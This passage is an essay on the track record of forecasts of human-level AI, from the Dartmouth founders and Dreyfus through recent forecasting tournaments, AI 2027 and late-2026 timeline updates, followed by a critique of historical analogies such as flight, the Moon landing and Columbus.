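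The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in saying how uncertain he was. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. He added only that it was "odds on" to happen within a century. In 1962 he settled on 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was a wait of 24 years compared with the 20 he had guessed in 1959.

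Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth organiser, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence. In a 1970 *Life* article, Brad Darrach attributed a more extreme prediction to him, the most extreme on record under his name, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher complained that Darrach had made up quotations. Darrach also wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald".

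Minsky later recalled that he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

### What other early researchers expected

Most researchers seem to have been less hopeful than these three. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. An earlier survey might have found more optimism, because some of the field's promises had already failed by 1972.

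Even the moderate answers in that survey did badly. The 50-year period ended in 2022, so by most people's standards nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic. The other four in ten may also have been too optimistic, or too pessimistic, but it is too early to tell.

Muehlhauser also points out that most early papers on AI made no prediction about how fast the field would move, and that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish one. Shannon was a partial exception. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as translation might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components together did what no single component could. Two years later he wrote that, barring a breakthrough, he expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons within a decade or two. He was right, which may be why people rarely quote this prediction. Today's language models are networks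 of roughly the kind he described, and they took much longer than two decades to arrive.

Investors lost money when the AI boom of the early 1980s ended, but the boom is weak evidence about predictions of AGI, because few people were making them at the time. Pessimists sometimes count it as a second failed promise of AGI, while Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow problem. One of them, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other about inflated expectations.

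### Dreyfus and the early denials

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also compared AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the Moon, wrote a report for RAND called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Armstrong and colleagues judge it much more accurate than the Dartmouth proposal. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and argued that programs would struggle with ambiguous language. He also argued that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that work differently from a computer program. He had noticed that early successes in the field repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

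Dreyfus had no training in AI, and a sensible reader in 1965 would probably have trusted the field's founders over him. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a warning about how hard it is to pick reliable forecasters in advance. But they studied five famous predictions, and an outsider who had been wrong would probably not have become famous. They are also generous in crediting Dreyfus with foreseeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, since a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

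Dreyfus's conclusions were worse than his analysis. He thought that computers might be near their limit, that nobody could yet do anything "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that intelligence would in the long run require machines that were not digital. Muehlhauser defends him by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about those methods, as Rutherford was right about bombarding atoms. But his literal claim covered every digital machine, including the ones that now run language models.

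Some of the early denials were weaker. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, seems to have argued in a 1961 book that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play draughts.

### Chess, Go and the Olympiad

Some forecasters were wrong about what an achievement in AI would mean. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, young AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess would have found the core of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

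In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could not play chess, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

The belief that a hard game needs general intelligence can mislead people in either direction. Someone who thinks AGI is far away will expect humans to keep winning the game for longer than they do, and someone who thinks a machine will soon win will expect AGI to come with it. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people still expected to reach general intelligence through game-playing systems, trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. This produced programs that beat everyone at the games they were trained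 on, but the general-purpose systems came from models trained to predict text, an approach few people had backed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. In a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel calls that answer wise and correct. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and people still do plenty of office work that AI can't.

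### Ninety-five predicted dates

Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of those 95, 62 came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared the dates. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

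| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 62 | 33 |
| AI expected 16 to 25 years ahead | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |
| Standard deviation of the dates, ignoring those after 2100 | 26 years | 27 years |

The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data don't support this theory, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

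Armstrong and Sotala's study found that experts and non-experts gave similar predictions of when AGI will arrive. People often cite it as proof that experts predict AGI no better than anyone else, but nobody can measure the predictions' accuracy until AGI arrives, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts might turn out to be closer. Still, the experts' dates were often 50 years apart, so many of them will be wrong by decades whenever AGI arrives, which is reason enough not to plan around any one expert's date.

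Armstrong and Sotala give a convincing explanation for the disagreement among predictions. Experts develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts AGI may wait a whole career without finding out. Predictions also depend on whether AGI needs new ideas or only more work and money. Managers can estimate how long hard work will take, but new ideas are harder to predict. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone in 2012 could have estimated when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved.

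The saying that AI is always 20 years away has weaker support, since about two-thirds of the predictions gave a different timeframe. The sample is also narrow. Of the 65 forecasts in the version that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. If they had known more people in machine learning, they might have found quite different predictions.

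### Recent forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of forecasting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known first. Four of these were about what AI systems could do, and on all four, progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

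| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results are not independent, because better language models improve scores on every such test. If they were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. It is safer to treat the table as one large surprise, which still counts against the superforecasters more than the experts.

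The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't simply underestimate all technology. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times the real figure. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who forecast well in the short run didn't share a particular view of the long-run dangers, so the results don't show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

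Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected AGI to arrive later than most of his colleagues do, also admits he was too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he recalls thinking that a gold-level model would take perhaps twice as long as it did. He had also expected the leading companies to take about ten years to reach revenues they now seem likely to reach by 2028 or 2029.

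### Recent forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice was worse than his forecast, since a medical student who followed it would have given up a job that hospitals still badly wanted to fill, partly because radiologists do more than read images.

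In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, or by September at the latest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Amodei later defended the forecast, saying that it had come true at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and that people had read too much into it. thezvi replies that it was still clearly wrong, which seems fair, since the forecast was about code in general rather than one company's code.

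Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's filing to go public, its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that September. This supports Amodei's claim about Anthropic, though not for the dates he originally gave. It is weak evidence about other firms, because a company that makes a coding tool is likely to use it more than anyone else.

The most thoroughly scored recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, in which AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75 per cent as more data came in. They were grading their own forecast, but the results did not favour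 it.

AI 2027's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5. A separate group of forecasters predicted 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. That group also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting only about half the actual figure.

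### Forecasts in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself.

This surprised even people who expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a probability of under 4 per cent for a speed-up this large. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland had previously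 expected such a system in about 2030. Within a year, these forecasters had overestimated progress for 2025 and then underestimated it for 2026.

There are reasons to be careful with the METR study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic argument for caution, that each further gain in AI takes more research than the last. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says the new forecasts move in the right direction but some people are overreacting,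 and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

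| Forecaster | When | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | Spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

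The dates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. An AI that does AI research better than anyone might not be able to do a lawyer's job, although Lifland and colleagues think the first ability would soon lead to the second. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI can automate all office work before 2028. The panel also answered months before the METR study, and may have been cautious even then. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but METR measured 3.1 hours just eighteen days after the survey opened.

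Some of the disagreement is real, however. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo differed mainly over whether AI systems could speed up AI research many times over without more computing power or new data. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent. Patel's forecast, quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026), is similar to Kokotajlo's but allows more time.

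In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague expected AGI to take another three decades, until about 2055. If "full automation" means roughly the same thing as AGI, Erdil moved his forecast 15 years earlier over the next 19 months.

### Whether the errors have changed direction

Most of the mistakes fall into a simple pattern by date, at least at first sight.

| Prediction | Direction of error | What was wrong |
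|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth founders, 1955: major advances in one summer | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Simon, 1957: chess champion within ten years | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Simon, 1960: any human work by 1980 | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Good, 1962: human-level AI and beyond by 1978 | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Minsky, 1967: AI largely solved within a generation | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Dreyfus, 1965: intelligence needs non-digital machines | Too pessimistic | Feasibility, if he meant it literally |
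| Hofstadter, 1979: no unbeatable program that plays only chess | Too pessimistic | Feasibility |
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a century until a computer wins at Go | Too pessimistic | Timing |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in five years | Too optimistic | Timing, and demand for radiologists |
| Tournament, 2022: four tests of AI | Too pessimistic | Timing |
| Amodei, 2025: 90 per cent of code within six months | Too optimistic | Timing |
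| *AI 2027*, on progress during 2025 | Too optimistic | Timing |
| Lifland and colleagues' model, August 2026: pace by November | Too pessimistic | Timing |

The table doesn't show that forecasters have learned caution or become too cautious, although the optimistic errors cluster in the early decades and the recent errors go both ways. Five of the first rows are promises by the founders, which are included because people remember them. The list would look different if it included the 1972 respondents who expected to wait more than 50 years.

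The questions have also changed. The founders mostly predicted human-level AI, so they could only look too optimistic. Forecasters since 2020 have mostly predicted test scores, revenue and the spread of coding tools, where they could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Someone with the same bias in both years could therefore appear in the table as an optimist in 1960 and a pessimist in 2022. The table doesn't include denials that AGI is possible, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's claim that it is mathematically impossible, because only achieving AGI could prove them wrong.

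The recent errors also don't divide neatly by subject. On tests, people underestimated AI's results at the Olympiad but overestimated its scores on a coding test. At work, they overestimated its use in radiology but underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

Revisions offer another way to look for bias. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way his forecast will move next, because if he could, he should have moved it already. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who had given at least two dates. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and many moved them later in 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, including Kokotajlo. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his estimate for when AI could replace a company's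 programmers went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Two reversals in about three years look more like a small group reacting to the same news than a steady bias in either direction.

A better test is to put the same questions to a fixed group before anyone knows the answers, as the 2022 tournament did. More of its questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, their forecasts will be among the first about AGI to prove too pessimistic.

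## Historical analogies for and against early AGI

Forecasters whose dates for AGI are decades apart are often looking at the same AI systems, and they differ partly because they disagree about which past episode those systems resemble. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests that people argue by analogy because nobody knows what to expect from AI or what to do about it, whereas someone who can compare it to nuclear fission knows both.

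People who expect early AGI and people who doubt it mostly draw on the same few stories, about the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Doubters most often cite the Moon landing. Since people did reach the Moon, these comparisons are more about method and timing than feasibility.

### What insiders could see

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that key inventions have often looked decades away, even to insiders, a few years before they arrived. His main examples were Wilbur Wright's estimate that powered flight was fifty years away and Enrico Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction. He thinks AI researchers, like Wright and Fermi, judge how far away an invention is by whether they can see how to build it, but not seeing how feels much the same two years before an invention as it does fifty years before.

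Yudkowsky thinks outsiders are even worse at predicting when a technology will arrive. The people who know most determine when something is invented, but nearly everyone else judges by their own knowledge. Shortly before Fermi built his reactor, he knew how to do it, while a physicist outside the project might have kept saying that a reactor was fifty years away even after Fermi's was running. People also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

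Yudkowsky concludes that if experts are about as likely to see no route to AGI when it is near as when it is far off, their failure to see one is weak evidence that it is far off. It also isn't evidence that AGI is near. He expected good forecasters to say that AGI could come tomorrow or in decades, whether it was near or far off.

Yudkowsky compared waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near to an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968. They had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.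 He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AI.

That prediction has held so far. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and forecasters still disagree about when AGI or something close to it will arrive, with dates from 2027 to about 2050. But people would also disagree if AGI were fifty years away, so their disagreement does little to confirm the rest of his argument.

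Yudkowsky's history is less secure than his reasoning, because he chose insiders who were surprised. Wilbur Wright was gloomy but still judged accurately what remained to be done, and Fermi had called a chain reaction unlikely, not impossible. He answers that a bystander couldn't have told the good forecasters from the enthusiasts and sceptics around them. That is true of Leo Szilard in 1933 but much less true of 1939, when many physicists thought a bomb plausible and anyone who followed the field could have known it.

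Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who call AGI distant have any real model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that it was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months one had reached about 70. The forecast still held, because programs did not pass 80 per cent until 2019. At least one panellist could therefore make a sound short-range forecast, but predicting what AI will do in 2050 is much harder.

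A survey of 352 AI researchers, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2017, is better evidence that long-range estimates are unreliable. Some respondents were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their forecast gave an even chance within 121 years. The second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have led them to give later dates. Even so, an estimate that changes by 77 years with the wording of the question is poor evidence for any date.

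### Knowing that and knowing when

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which accompanies their 2025 book on superintelligence, that people can know dangerous AI is coming without knowing when. Their example is Szilard, who helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They conclude that governments should act without waiting for a date.

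The 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed was more cautious about the bomb than this account suggests. It said that a chain reaction was almost certain in the immediate future, though the first one came more than three years later. It called powerful bombs conceivable, "though much less certain", and said they might be too heavy for aircraft. Szilard was so confident about the reaction because he and others had just counted the neutrons from splitting uranium. The analogy to AI is weakest here, because nobody has yet made a measurement that settles as much about AGI as the neutron count settled about uranium.

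Yudkowsky and Soares also write that *The New York Times* "confidently asserted" in 1903 that flight would take a million years, but the editors were joking. Their better example is a May 2025 article in the same newspaper, which said that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could recognise irony. Tests had shown by late 2024 that it often could.

In 2021, the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a website for predicting events, was that the first general AI would arrive in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that. A forecast that shifts by sixteen years in two years is too unstable to plan around, but the shift doesn't show that the right date is even earlier than 2033.

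### A continent in the way

The futurist David Wood (2018), in *Christopher Columbus and the surprising future of AI*, is more generous to sceptics of early AGI, comparing them to the scholars who advised European courts against paying for Columbus's voyage. Columbus thought Japan was about 3,700 kilometres west of the Canary Islands, when the accepted figure was closer to 20,000. He had mixed up two kinds of mile and believed that Europe and Asia stretched 225 degrees around the globe instead of about 150. His critics were right about the distance, but neither they nor he knew about America, which he reached after five weeks.

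Wood grants that current methods are very unlikely to lead to AGI, but he thinks researchers may come across some other kind of AI on the way, which he calls "Artificial Unexpected Intelligence". It could change history by itself and also make AGI quicker to reach.

Later events fit Wood's argument, because an unexpected kind of AI did appear that was well short of AGI. OpenAI had published its first GPT language model a month before he wrote, but it attracted little public notice, and few researchers then expected general-purpose systems to come from predicting text.

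Most people who sail into an unknown ocean don't find a continent. In 1291 the brothers Ugolino and Vadino Vivaldi left Genoa to reach India by way of the Atlantic and never came back, and nobody compares AI to their voyage. Wood partly answers this objection by noting that there was only one Columbus, while scores or perhaps hundreds of AI projects are under way and only one has to succeed. He also concedes that the range of possible minds is far harder to chart than an ocean, so his analogy gives no probability that any of them will succeed.

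### Unseen paths and unseen obstacles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders try to allow for both kinds of surprise. They compare developing a technology to crossing a foggy forest where giant boulders block some of the paths. Even if a guide has met a boulder on every path so far, there may still be a way through, because one open path is enough. But a guide on a clear path in the right direction can't be sure that it leads to the other side, let alone that the party will get there within twenty years.

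Self-driving cars are their best example of boulders. They list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when such cars would arrive, grading 27 as too optimistic and leaving the other four open. As with predictions of AGI, only predictions of early dates could be proven wrong while people were still waiting for the technology. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, so the boulders delayed the technology without blocking it.

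Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise against extreme confidence, yet they put the chance of AGI transforming the economy by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They reply that giving a low probability doesn't always require confidence. Someone who knows only that a twenty-sided die is weighted in some way should still give each face about 5 per cent. For AGI, they list 20 ways the future could go without it and two ways it could go with it, which gives 9 per cent. But they admit that if they had listed two without it and 20 with it, the same method would give 91 per cent, which undermines most of their reply. Their 0.4 per cent must therefore depend on their ten separate estimates and on the deadline, since much the same steps give 41 per cent by 2100.

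### Trees and aeroplanes

The oldest of the doubters' analogies comes from Hubert Dreyfus. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon.

Dreyfus had reasons for comparing AI researchers to someone climbing a tree to reach the Moon. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years, and good translation still seemed far off. A chess program that its makers had praised lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He thought such stalls could mean that progress was getting harder with every step, as it does for a spacecraft nearing the speed of light, or that there was a gap like the one between the treetop and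 the Moon. He believed there was a gap and that researchers had nearly reached it.

Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote that nobody had shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold. The analogy helps his case less than he wanted because, as he acknowledged, physicists did eventually make gold from lead, though they had to work on the atomic nucleus to do it.

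A stall in AI progress is real evidence, but mainly about the method that stalled. Dreyfus listed everyday language among the activities where digital computers would necessarily have the least success, but they have since had some of their major successes there. Researchers overcame most of the difficulties he described by changing the method while still using digital computers.

Dreyfus's more specific claims about what computers could not do were easier to test. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) ridiculed an argument that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. By the late 1980s, Russell Andersson at Bell Labs had built a robot that played it.

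Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, offers a more detailed version of the old analogy about trying to reach the Moon with longer ladders. In his telling, AI researchers spent decades on balloons, kites and gliders, until deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, gave them an engine light enough for powered flight. He expects AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which can't be done by improving an aeroplane. In surveys, he usually predicts that human-level intelligence will take ten or twenty times as long as the second most pessimistic respondent predicts.

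Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. A rocket would need twice the speed to escape a planet as dense as the Earth but twice as wide. By the rocket equation, doubling the speed squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. A rocket that needs a ratio of 100 on Earth would need 10,000 on that planet, and 100 million on one four times as wide as the Earth. A small error about the size of a problem can therefore lead to a huge error about its difficulty.

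The history of rockets gives less support to the case against early AGI. Rocket pioneers started work before aeroplanes had reached their limits. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903, the year the Wrights flew, and people walked on the Moon 66 years later. If AGI needs a different technology from today's AI, as reaching the Moon needed rockets rather than aeroplanes, somebody may be working on it now.

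A commenter on the piece objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there are plenty of useful machines to build between today's AI and AGI. The commenter preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that making the substances of living things required a vital force, until chemists learned to make them, starting with the simpler ones. The commenter also conceded that useful intermediate machines could encourage people to keep building ladders.

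Brooks (2017) based his long timelines partly on the claim that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is no longer true, since AI systems now repair bugs in real software and write most of Anthropic's code. Brooks also expected people to stay involved in most uses of AI for many decades, which has held so far.

Brooks's main premise, that no improvement of the current approach will reach AGI, is much harder to test. Anyone who accepts the analogy can call an AI that solves the Navier–Stokes problem a very fast aeroplane, and can dismiss each later advance the same way until AGI arrives. Brooks himself complained in 2017 that nobody can refute people who describe future AI as if it were magic. He also admits that he believed the premise first and then found an analogy to fit it.

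Brooks expects other methods to replace deep learning over time, and what he is claiming depends on whether any of them count as rockets. If they are all just better aeroplanes, he is making a bold claim that nobody can check yet. If some are rockets, he is saying that AGI needs further inventions, which many people who expect it soon would accept.

### Whether a theory has to come first

Evans also uses the Moon landings, but to contrast what the Apollo engineers knew with what AI researchers know. The engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, knew how far they had to go, and could work out what would happen if they made a rocket 25 per cent bigger. AI researchers don't know what general intelligence is, why language models work so well or how much further they have to go. Evans still answers "Maybe, yes!" to whether ever larger models will get there, and he doesn't conclude that AGI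 is distant.

No one has an equation for intelligence like the rocket equation, which gives the kind of answer he has in mind. If engineers raise the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass by a quarter, its final speed goes up by about 22 per cent of the exhaust speed (ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22).

Evans is too generous to Apollo, however. Pressure waves in the burning fuel kept destroying early versions of the F-1 engine, five of which lifted each Moon rocket, and the engineers had no theory of how to stop them. Over about 2,000 full-scale tests, they set off small bombs inside running engines and altered the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died away by themselves. The steam engine is an even clearer case of practice coming before theory. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first good theory of how much work such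 an engine could do until 1824.

Evans considers a similar reply, that Galileo made his observations before Newton had a theory to explain them. He answers that people can watch the rocket going up and still not know how far away the Moon is. He is right, because inventors can succeed without a theory, but nobody can then predict when they will. The Apollo analogy is therefore a reason to be unsure whether AGI will come early or late.

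Evans thinks Newton could have checked the calculations for the Saturn rocket, at least in principle. Brooks imagines showing Newton an iPhone, and suspects that Newton would not guess that it needs recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. People judging a language model are in much the same position as Newton with the phone, except that they can test the model as often as they like.

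Developers have learned from testing to predict fairly well how a model's errors in guessing the next word will shrink as they add data and computing power. But they can't work out from this what jobs the model will be able to do, so Evans's 2024 claim is still largely true.

### Birds and brains

None of these doubters says that AGI is impossible in principle. Brooks writes that he would never have started working on AI if he thought it was, and Evans knows of no law of physics against it. Even Dreyfus, who thought AI would need an entirely different sort of computer, called the human brain that computer's "only existing prototype".

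People who expect AGI cite the brain as a working example, as believers in flying machines cited birds. But the heaviest flying birds weigh under 20 kilograms, so they didn't show that wings could carry a man, which Simon Newcomb doubted. Similarly, brains show that living tissue can do general intellectual work on about 20 watts, but not that a digital computer can do it or what resources it would need.

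Some philosophers think computers will never achieve AGI. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), John Searle and Colin McGinn would say that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution. This objection is weaker if AGI is defined by what a system can do. A program that did all the work of lawyers, chemists and novelists would then qualify, whatever else it lacked. To rule out such a program, Searle would have to show that what computers lack is needed for that work.

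A brain can be hard to copy even when we have one to study. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a small worm with only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, for decades. In 2017 Brooks reported that the project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway to its goal, and in 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. This is a serious problem for plans to build AGI by simulating a brain. It matters less for other approaches, since inventors who copied flapping wings also failed, and the Wrights succeeded with fixed wings and propellers.

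Aeroplanes also came to fly faster and carry more than any bird. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for AI that similarly surpasses humans. The researchers see no fundamental obstacle that would keep systems built by current methods from exceeding human ability.

### Whether measured progress changes the case

AI researchers have dozens of trends to extrapolate, while the mapmaker in the year 800 had none, which is the best reason to think that his case has little to do with theirs.

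Shah and colleagues assume that such trends are fairly smooth, meaning that AI's general ability won't jump far ahead as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They allow for the pace to change from year to year, because AI might speed up the research. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and they plan for systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

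Evans objects that nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and extrapolate to the point where they meet. METR has since produced something close to such a chart. Its researchers measure how long tasks take skilled people, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows what task length would amount to AGI, so Evans could say that the Moon is still missing from the chart. But this uncertainty matters less than it seems if the trend is exponential. A year-long task is twelve times as long as a month-long one, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. In 2025 METR found that the task length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, someone who thinks AGI must be able to do year-long tasks would expect it only about 25 months later than someone who thinks month-long tasks are enough.

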